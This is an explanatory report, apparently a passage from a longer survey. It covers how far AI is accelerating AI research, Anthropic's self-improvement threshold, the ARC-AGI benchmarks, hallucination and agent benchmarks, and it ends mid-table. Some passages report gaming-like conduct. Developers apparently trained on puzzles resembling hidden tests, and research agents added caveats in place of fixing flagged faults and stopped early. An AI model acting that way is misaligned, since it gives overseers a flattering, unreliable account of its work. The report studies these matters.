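Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. Capability depends on both training compute and methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size and causes of the speed-up.
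2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, the labour gain has to be the square of the gain in methods, so it is between 4- and 9-fold. This is the research equation with λ = 0.5 for labour alone.
3. Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so after some months of faster progress the gain has to be larger still, perhaps about 10-fold.

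The result is close to the 12-fold average in the staff polls, which Cotra finds surprising. But the agreement only weakly supports either figure, because small changes in her assumptions change the result a lot. If compute has supplied 62% of progress, as the threefold estimate of algorithmic progress implies, methods would need to improve 3.6 times as fast, and the second step alone would give a 13-fold labour gain. If the true acceleration is 1.4-fold and compute supplies half of progress, methods need to improve only 1.8 times as fast, and the labour gain is about 3-fold. Labour and experiments may also be harder to substitute for each other than her formula assumes. In that case, even a very large labour gain might not double the pace, and one of the other explanations would become more likely.

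### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says it has not reached that point. But AI can speed up its own progress long before then, because each better model helps people build the next one a little faster.

Whether this feedback runs away depends on its strength, s. Suppose that each 1% rise in capability leads, through AI's help with research, to a further rise of s%. Total growth is then the growth from other sources plus s times itself:

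growth = g₀ + s × growth

growth = g₀ / (1 − s)

Here g₀ is the growth that people, money and compute would produce without AI's help. At s = 0.2, the feedback raises long-run growth by a quarter, and at s = 0.5, it doubles it. In both cases, progress still depends on g₀ and stops if other inputs stop improving. At s = 1, the formula breaks down because each improvement is enough to produce the next one without outside input. Above 1, each improvement is larger than the one before.

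Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where the loop sustains itself at 1, its current strength would be between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI's help would raise long-run growth by 11–25%. Naam argues that because progress gets harder, even maintaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources and may require better AI. In the loop that Cunningham and colleagues model, one low elasticity would be enough to keep the feedback weak. For example, coding help that becomes ten times better adds little if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

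METR's later figures suggest a stronger loop. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 1.9, or about 38% of current progress. If that were the long-run share, s would be about 0.38, and the loop would have to become about 2.6 times stronger to sustain itself. The 0.38 depends on the 80% figure, which is a guess. It may also be too high, because a sudden improvement in AI assistance can raise growth for a year or two before the easy gains run out.

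Cotra instead expects the speed-up to compound as better models help researchers more. She says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, data or compute over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it is not confident in its conclusion. The loop's strength can change, so Naam's estimate could have been right for earlier models and too low for the newest ones. One year of acceleration is too little to show whether the loop keeps getting stronger or strengthened only once.

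A self-sustaining loop in AI research would not necessarily make the whole economy grow much faster. Fortune (2026) reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss forecasts of double-digit GDP growth in the next decade. Moll says such growth would require, among other things, automation to spread through the economy far faster than it ever has.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the threshold requires Anthropic to see, or expect to see, capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute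 or other inputs.

Estimates have moved close to the threshold over a few months.

| Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version of the same report | just below 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | at least 1.5 |
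| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's estimate from AECI, November | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |

The first three entries come from Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the private report, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. The public version gave readers less sense of how close the company was. According to ETV Bharat, METR concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

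The estimates do not all use the same baseline. Benzinga describes the August figure as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, whereas METR's 1.9 is a comparison with the past. METR guesses that causes other than AI would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.18, so AI makes current progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A company could therefore truthfully say that AI has not doubled its speed, even if it works nearly twice as fast as it used to.

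Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in early November, says the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Whether it has depends partly on the baseline, which the policy defines as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the ratio would fall if Anthropic had an earlier, faster period that counts as sustained. The requirement about causes is easier to meet, since the policy requires only that AI be a plausible explanation, and METR considers it the most likely one. McCandlish has promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and of where it stands against the policy.

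## Which limitations have disappeared and which remain

If AI is speeding up AI research, the models' remaining failings should shrink sooner, unless current approaches cannot fix them. Critics have named many failings that they say current approaches cannot fix, often with an example, so anyone can now compare their claims with later results.

Some claims about limitations are too vague to test. *What if generative AI is reaching its limits?* (Kemp, 2025), a European Parliament research paper, warned that well-known weaknesses "might not simply disappear" with more data, processing power or smarter training. Because it says "might", the warning is compatible with almost any later result. A claim is more useful if it names something a tester can try.

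### Eight dated claims

Two of the critics in the table, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, have long opposed the view that larger language models will be enough. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, set out his objections in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) and has published yearly predictions since. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave his example in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles and co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, made two predictions in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The other claims come from an Apple research team's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), and the ARC Prize Foundation.

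| Critic and date | Claim | Test | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, January 2018 | Deep learning works best with thousands of examples or more | Learning an unfamiliar game | Wrong for simple games; still right about initial training |
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained on text alone will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Asking the question | Wrong by 2023 |
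| Chollet, December 2024 | Larger models of the 2019–2023 kind will not solve ARC-AGI-1 | Models that answer without reasoning first | Still right in March 2026 |
| Chollet, December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 may score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-2 | Right about o3, which scored in single digits; a later model scored 90.4% |
| Marcus, January 2025 | Models will go on inventing facts | Factual questions | Right, though some models do it less |
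| Apple, June 2025 | Reasoning models collapse on puzzles above a certain complexity | Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing | Partly right about the models tested; some of the puzzles were impossible |
| Patel, June 2025 | Models do not get better at a job with practice, as people do | No standard test | Right about the model itself; stored notes help within a task |
| ARC Prize, before March 2026 | People will need fewer actions than AI to master a new game | ARC-AGI-3 | Wrong by September 2026 |

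Claims based on one task fared worst. LeCun's example failed within about a year, and the human lead in action efficiency lasted less than six months after the test's launch. Claims about how the models work, such as the one about models that don't reason before answering, have lasted longer. These eight claims aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often critics are right in general. Optimists have also been wrong. In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that invented facts would be largely gone by 2025.

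### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI series is the best record of a limitation that developers repeatedly overcame and testers then found again in another form. Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he wanted puzzles on which stored knowledge would be little help. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side. The solver has to infer the one rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the latest version, people take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

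Making language models larger hardly improved their scores on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The winner of a 2020 competition had already reached about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations by brute force. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, concluded that language models store millions of small procedures and can retrieve the right one, but can't combine them into a new one to solve a new problem.

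In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize put the cost at about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, respectively, compared with about $5 for a person. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough. He thought o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning and so built a new procedure for each puzzle, which was the ability he had found missing. OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company knew how much that had helped.

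ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It still uses grids, but its puzzles combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds each. Reasoning models scored below 10% at launch. The best entry in that year's competition, which limits computing power, scored 24% at about $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The leading entries relied on what *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) calls refinement loops, in which the system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples, revises it and repeats.

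Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian nonprofit, won the competition in December with 91.25%, using open-source AI without internet access, according to its press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Four teams passed 85%, the foundation's threshold for its grand prize.

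Part of this rise probably came from training on similar puzzles. The foundation keeps the scored puzzles private, but they resemble the public ones closely enough for a developer to generate millions more like them, have a model solve them, and train on the solutions that pass a check. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. That is ARC's colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

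### ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaces static puzzles with small games, partly to make such practice less useful. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The designers made the private games different from the 25 public ones. They considered two games probably too alike if a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

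The score depends on how many actions a model needs. For each level it completes, the score is the square of the human baseline divided by the model's own count:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. One that takes ten times as many would score 1%, but the test stops a model at five times the human median. Models get a little extra credit for beating people, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

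When ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. Its paper a few weeks later gave 0.50% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The human 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, whereas a model's score also falls with every wasted move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under the models' scoring rule. OpenAI had an interest in a lower human figure, but it is right that the scoring rules differ. Even with the lower human figure, the gap at launch was very large.

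| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Early model scores | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | single digits | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Later in 2026 | | 91.25% (competition winner) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

GPT-6 Astra received both scores on the same day in September, each with a different harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and sends its moves back. The two harnesses differ in how much the model can remember.

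The Standard harness is the same for every developer. In July, OpenAI described how the harness handled an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the visible reply. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 40 grids at most, and the model had to work out much of the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the oldest messages with a summary, a technique it calls compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output.

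ARC Prize then added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features a developer offers with its own model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the scores and the cost of each full run at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
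| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Memory affected the score far more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The odd result for low effort in the Standard harness may have the same cause. With reasoning switched off, a model has to do its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, but at low effort it may move that working into private reasoning, which the harness discards.

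Which score is fairer depends on the question. According to The Decoder, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings open to every customer if testers report them along with the cost. Some evidence supports his distinction. A harness that researchers had designed around three of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Retaining reasoning, by contrast, is already how OpenAI's products work, but it makes rival models harder to compare because each developer's memory features differ.

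The widely quoted jump from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for Astra mixes the two harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With memory features, it rose from 38.3% to 99.9%, though the 38.3% was on the public games and the 99.9% on harder private ones. Astra gained more than 50 points in both comparisons, so the choice of harness doesn't explain away its improvement. Later results confirmed the trend. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with an adapter and 72.56% for the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition.

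### False statements made with confidence

A language model can state a falsehood in the same tone as a fact, a failing that researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace the problem to both stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. To produce only true statements, it would in effect have to tell true statements from plausible false ones. The paper proves that errors in the first task are at least about twice the errors in the second:

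rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − small corrections

A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can't infer a date it hasn't learned. If it misjudges 10% of a balanced set of true and false birthday statements, about 20% or more of the birthdays it produces will be wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, links the error rate to the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

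Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining earns nothing, so a developer who wants high scores will end up with a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues would deduct points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. Below that, abstaining scores higher.

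OpenAI published a comparison alongside the paper. On a set of difficult factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers because it declined more often, but ranking by accuracy alone would place it slightly lower. Some testers now penalise such errors. IBTimes UK describes a legal benchmark that gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation.

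This evidence partly supports each side of the dispute. The statistical argument doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on any particular type of network, so a different architecture trained to match the same text would have the same problem. But a finished product can avoid it by looking things up or declining to answer. More computing power won't remove the problem by itself, though different incentives in training could make it much rarer.

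### Unreliability over long work

LeCun argued in 2023 that a system that produces text one word at a time is bound to fail on long tasks, because each word carries some chance of error. Like Sinha and colleagues' formula for tasks with many steps, his argument assumes that no mistake can be undone. But reasoning models often detect their mistakes and backtrack, and the tasks that agents can finish have become several times longer each year.

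Consistency is still a problem on work of ordinary length. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, that would mean about 91% accuracy on a single attempt. Actual single-attempt accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%, depending on whether the model always failed the remaining questions or missed each one only once. Running the model several times and comparing the answers catches occasional slips, but it doesn't help with questions the model gets wrong every time.

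### Learning after deployment

Patel argued that language models don't get better at a job over six months as a person does, and that this would hold back their economic use more than a lack of intelligence would. A model's weights stay fixed after training, however many people correct it. Developers could keep training it on its own work, but a network that learns new material tends to lose some of the old. Researchers have known about this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. Developers would also need to stop the model from learning users' mistakes or repeating their secrets.

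Developers mostly work around this by storing notes, records or summaries outside the weights and adding them to the model's input later. Astra's scores show how much such memory can help within one task. ARC competitors have gone further with test-time training, in which a system briefly adjusts its weights using the examples in a single puzzle. This method reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, when GPT-4o scored 5%.

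Neither method yet amounts to what Patel described. ARC-AGI-3 measures learning in games that people can finish in about 20 minutes, while a test of learning on the job would have to follow the same model for weeks. Memory outside the weights is clearly improving, but no comparable measurement shows how fast methods that change the weights themselves are progressing.

### How much data learning takes

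People confuse the amount of data needed to train a model with the amount of experience a trained model needs to learn something new.

The first, the difference between how much language children and models learn from, is still enormous. A child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to researchers who run the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on that amount. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly 10,000 times as much. LeCun counts visual data as well and finds that children take in more than models. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, or 10^15 bytes in total, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. In his view, text contains too little information about the world. But most of what the eye receives is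 repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak and reason, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of what learning requires.

The second quantity changed sharply in 2026. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they solved a game, but a model that grasps the rules usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

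This doesn't settle the question for richer settings. LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. The small grids of ARC-AGI-3 follow fixed rules and leave out most of what makes driving hard. Outsiders also can't tell how many similar games, if any, OpenAI used in training, and that practice would count toward the total the model needed.

### Unfamiliar situations and Marcus's argument

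Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well to examples like those they were trained on and poorly to others. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he describes a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. Given an odd number, it copies everything except the final 1, because that digit never changed in training. A person would immediately see that the rule is to copy every digit. Marcus thinks AI needs explicit symbols and rules alongside neural networks, a combination called neurosymbolic AI.

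In March 2026 the foundation still held a similar view. Its ARC-AGI-3 paper says reasoning models can automate a field if they have absorbed enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. It argues that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way. Astra's results six months later are evidence against the strongest form of this claim, since the private games were unlike the public ones and came without instructions. The foundation now calls the results "meaningful progress towards generalization", but because the games have closed, predictable rules, it does not think Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

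Marcus also argued in 2025 that models which write and run code have adopted the symbols he recommended, so their success vindicates him. One of the foundation's experiments fits this argument. When Astra had a place to run code, it wrote a program for a maze game, added rules for combat and for moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. But it scored 99.9% in the adapter without a place to run code, using only its own shorthand to keep track of objects and plans. Whether that shorthand counts as the symbols Marcus had in mind is partly a matter of definition. If it does, neural networks learned to use symbols without anyone building them in, which weakens his case that the field needed a different method.

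### LeCun on world models

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun argues that an intelligent agent needs a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what will happen if it takes a given action, so that it can compare plans before acting. He would build this model by training a system, mostly on video, to predict only an abstract summary of the next state. He thinks predicting every word or pixel is the wrong approach because most details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, are unpredictable and irrelevant.

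Language models nevertheless seem to build such simulations. Astra's notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and what effects different moves would have. LeCun can fairly answer that a turn-based grid is very easy to simulate, since nothing moves until the player does and every state fits into a few thousand characters. His argument concerns continuous, noisy surroundings, such as a kitchen. The evidence from text and games has refuted his table example but has not tested that stronger claim. Household robots would test it much better than another on-screen benchmark.

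### The Illusion of Thinking

Apple's team tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles whose difficulty it could raise gradually. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Accuracy was high for small stacks and fell to zero for larger ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy reached zero, the models wrote less reasoning, although they hadn't reached their output limit. Giving them the solution method hardly helped. The team concluded that the models don't reason in a way that generalises.

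Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which began partly as a joke and listed an AI model as co-author. Some of its calculations were wrong, but two of its objections were serious. Writing out every move for a tall tower could exceed the models' output limit, and models did well when asked to write a program that solved the puzzle instead. In River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat, the versions with six or more pairs had no solution, but Apple had marked models as failing when they didn't solve them.

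A Spanish-led team reran both experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models solved solvable versions of River Crossing with more than 100 pairs. They still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages, so the output limit didn't fully explain their failures.

A model's success rate can fall steeply as puzzles get longer, even if its reasoning hasn't changed. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi, with 1,023 moves, about 36% of the time, and a 12-disk tower, with 4,095 moves, less than 2% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes a system that reduced such errors by giving each move to a separate call of a small model and taking repeated votes on the answer. It completed a 20-disk tower, with 1,048,575 moves. The system had the solution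 method from the start, so it demonstrated reliable execution, not an ability to discover the method. Apple was right that a single run of the models it tested couldn't execute a long procedure dependably, but its broader conclusion about reasoning doesn't follow from that.

### What a disappearance proves

A limitation can disappear for at least three reasons, which have different implications for future progress. Larger models may have overcome it, developers may have trained models for the test that exposed it, or they may have added tools, memory or longer computation, sometimes at a much higher price. ARC results reflect all three, though size alone added only five percentage points between GPT-3 and GPT-4o. The Decoder attributes the saturation of ARC's first two versions largely to software built around the models.

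Old and new models should be compared on a fixed test, with the same problems and conditions. The rise from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra meets this standard, but the jump to 99.9% doesn't. A fixed test can't show whether a model was trained to do well on it, and its results become less trustworthy the longer the test has been public.

If a general ability has improved, scores should also rise on new kinds of problems that developers haven't seen. ARC-AGI-3 tested whether the progress measured by ARC-AGI-2 carried over to such problems, and the near-zero scores in March suggested that little had. OpenAI's experiment in July complicated this reading, because ARC-AGI-3 had changed how much the models could remember as well as what they had to solve. A good test of this kind would change the problems but not the conditions the models work under.

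The o3 preview gained 12 points on ARC-AGI-1 by spending about 170 times as much, which shows that the ability was possible but not that it was practical. The competition results are better evidence of real improvement, because entrants have limited computing and the best score on ARC-AGI-2 still rose from 24% to 91% in a year. Models still cost much more than people at these games. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game across the set of 55, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they completed.

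A limitation has disappeared for practical purposes only if people stop running into it in their own work, using unpolished prompts. A model can set records on hard problems while an old failing returns in everyday requests. In the spring, ARC Prize wrote in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that its games make the same demands as real-world tasks, but by September it was stressing that they lack the real world's open-endedness. Independent researchers quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attribute Astra's record scores to heavily optimised prompts. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that the later GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, a weakness he thought earlier models had overcome. His account rests on users' impressions and his own, and OpenAI's chief executive,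 Sam Altman, conceded only that the new models need work to be "nice to work with".

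## Whether higher scores become finished work

Ordinary work differs from test questions in ways that affect a better model's value. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, their goals change, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did them well.

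Suppose a manager asks an analyst why sales fell in the north. A benchmark version of this task would come with the right data files, a single correct answer and a program to check it. On the job, the analyst has to work out whether "sales" means orders or payments, remember that the warehouse changed its product codes in March, and decide when to stop looking. An AI agent lacks most of this background unless someone writes it down, which also takes time. The manager can't check the answer without repeating much of the work.

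### Professional tasks with full instructions

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to test models on paid work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished version of each. Other experts in the same occupation then compared that version with a model's, without knowing which was which.

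The best model in autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Scores have risen quickly on economically valuable work, but each task comes with all the necessary files and instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more context, so they would probably do worse on a typical request from a busy manager. An expert's preference for one of two documents also doesn't show that either is good enough to use.

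The time it takes to check the work limits the gain even on these tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who lets the model try first, reviews the result and does the task herself if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

A task took a professional about 404 minutes on average, while GPT-5 needed only four or five minutes and reviewing its work took 109. GPT-5's work won or tied against the professional's about 39% of the time. If she keeps those results and does the other 61% of tasks herself, the expected total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes per task. Using GPT-5 therefore makes her only 1.12 times as fast, even though the model works about 90 times as fast as she does.

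At GPT-5.4's 83%, the same formula gives a 2.2-fold speed-up. A perfect model would raise this to only 3.6-fold, because the review would still take 109 minutes. Further gains would require faster reviews or trusting the model enough to skip some of them. The formula overstates the practical gain because it assumes that the reviewer always recognises a bad result.

### Freelance projects and desktop workflows

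Models did far worse on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published within weeks of GDPval. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human reviewers compared each agent's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

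Project length alone cannot explain the difference between 47.6% and 2.5%, since GDPval tasks took nearly seven hours on average. Most GDPval tasks call for documents, spreadsheets or slides, which language models produce fairly easily. Many freelance projects require an agent to use design software and then look at or listen to the result. Reviewers rejected nearly half of the agents' attempts for poor quality and over a third for being incomplete, with some attempts having both problems. These results show that a model could match professionals at writing reports while failing at almost all design work, but they predate the large improvements of 2026.

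OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can operate ordinary desktop software. Its 108 workflows take people a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). An agent needs more than 250 steps on average, up from fewer than 30 in the first version, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Most workflows require using information from one program in another. Typical failures include losing track of a constraint, forgetting an intermediate result and not checking the final one.

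The new version reports both full completion and partial credit, and the two can differ widely. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of passing each of a workflow's ten checkpoints, its average partial score is 90%, but it completes only 35% of workflows. Another agent could average 90% by completing nine of every ten workflows perfectly and failing every checkpoint in the tenth. A company would usually prefer the second agent, because someone has to find and fix the mistakes in most of the first agent's work.

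Even the same workflows can test different things, depending on the setup. Most agents in the official comparison use only the mouse and keyboard, but *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes one that can also run commands in the operating system. When a workflow needs information or permission from a user, a language model plays that user, and in the *LongHorizon-Harness* tests it was the same model as the agent. Misunderstandings may be less likely in that arrangement than with a hurried colleague, so the scores may overstate how well the agent would perform in everyday use.

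Scores for the same model also vary with the kind of work. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model to hunt security bugs?* reports that Google's newest model scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, but 51.3% on AutomationBench, which tests whole business processes. Google says both were the highest scores of any model. The 27-point gap shows that a software score alone is a poor predictor of performance on other work, though it doesn't measure exactly how much harder business processes are, because the two tests have different scoring rules.

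### Research without a known answer

Instructions are much less complete in research, where part of the work is deciding what to try. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central research questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the original authors graded the agents' papers.

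The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both papers. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. A run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account by members of the team, reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. The agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the paper. They also stopped with hours left and less than half of their budget for AI use spent.

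The rejections are weaker evidence than the agents' behaviour. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and after months on the same question they may have preferred their own approach. Two questions are also too few to estimate how often agents would fail. But the logs show, independently of the reviewers' preferences, that the agents left budget unused and failed to revise the plan. This suggests that they lacked judgement about their own progress. Tests with an automatic grader hardly measure that judgement, because the agent learns from the grader whether it has succeeded.

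### OpenAI's records of research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, was the first detailed record of how agents perform on thousands of real requests from an AI company's staff. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each request would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. It counted only requests whose outcome the classifier could establish. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several task lengths, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

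On the same day, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition doesn't include a success rate, so the claim can be true even if the system usually fails at such tasks.

According to OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The results varied greatly by type of work.

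| Type of work | Success rate |
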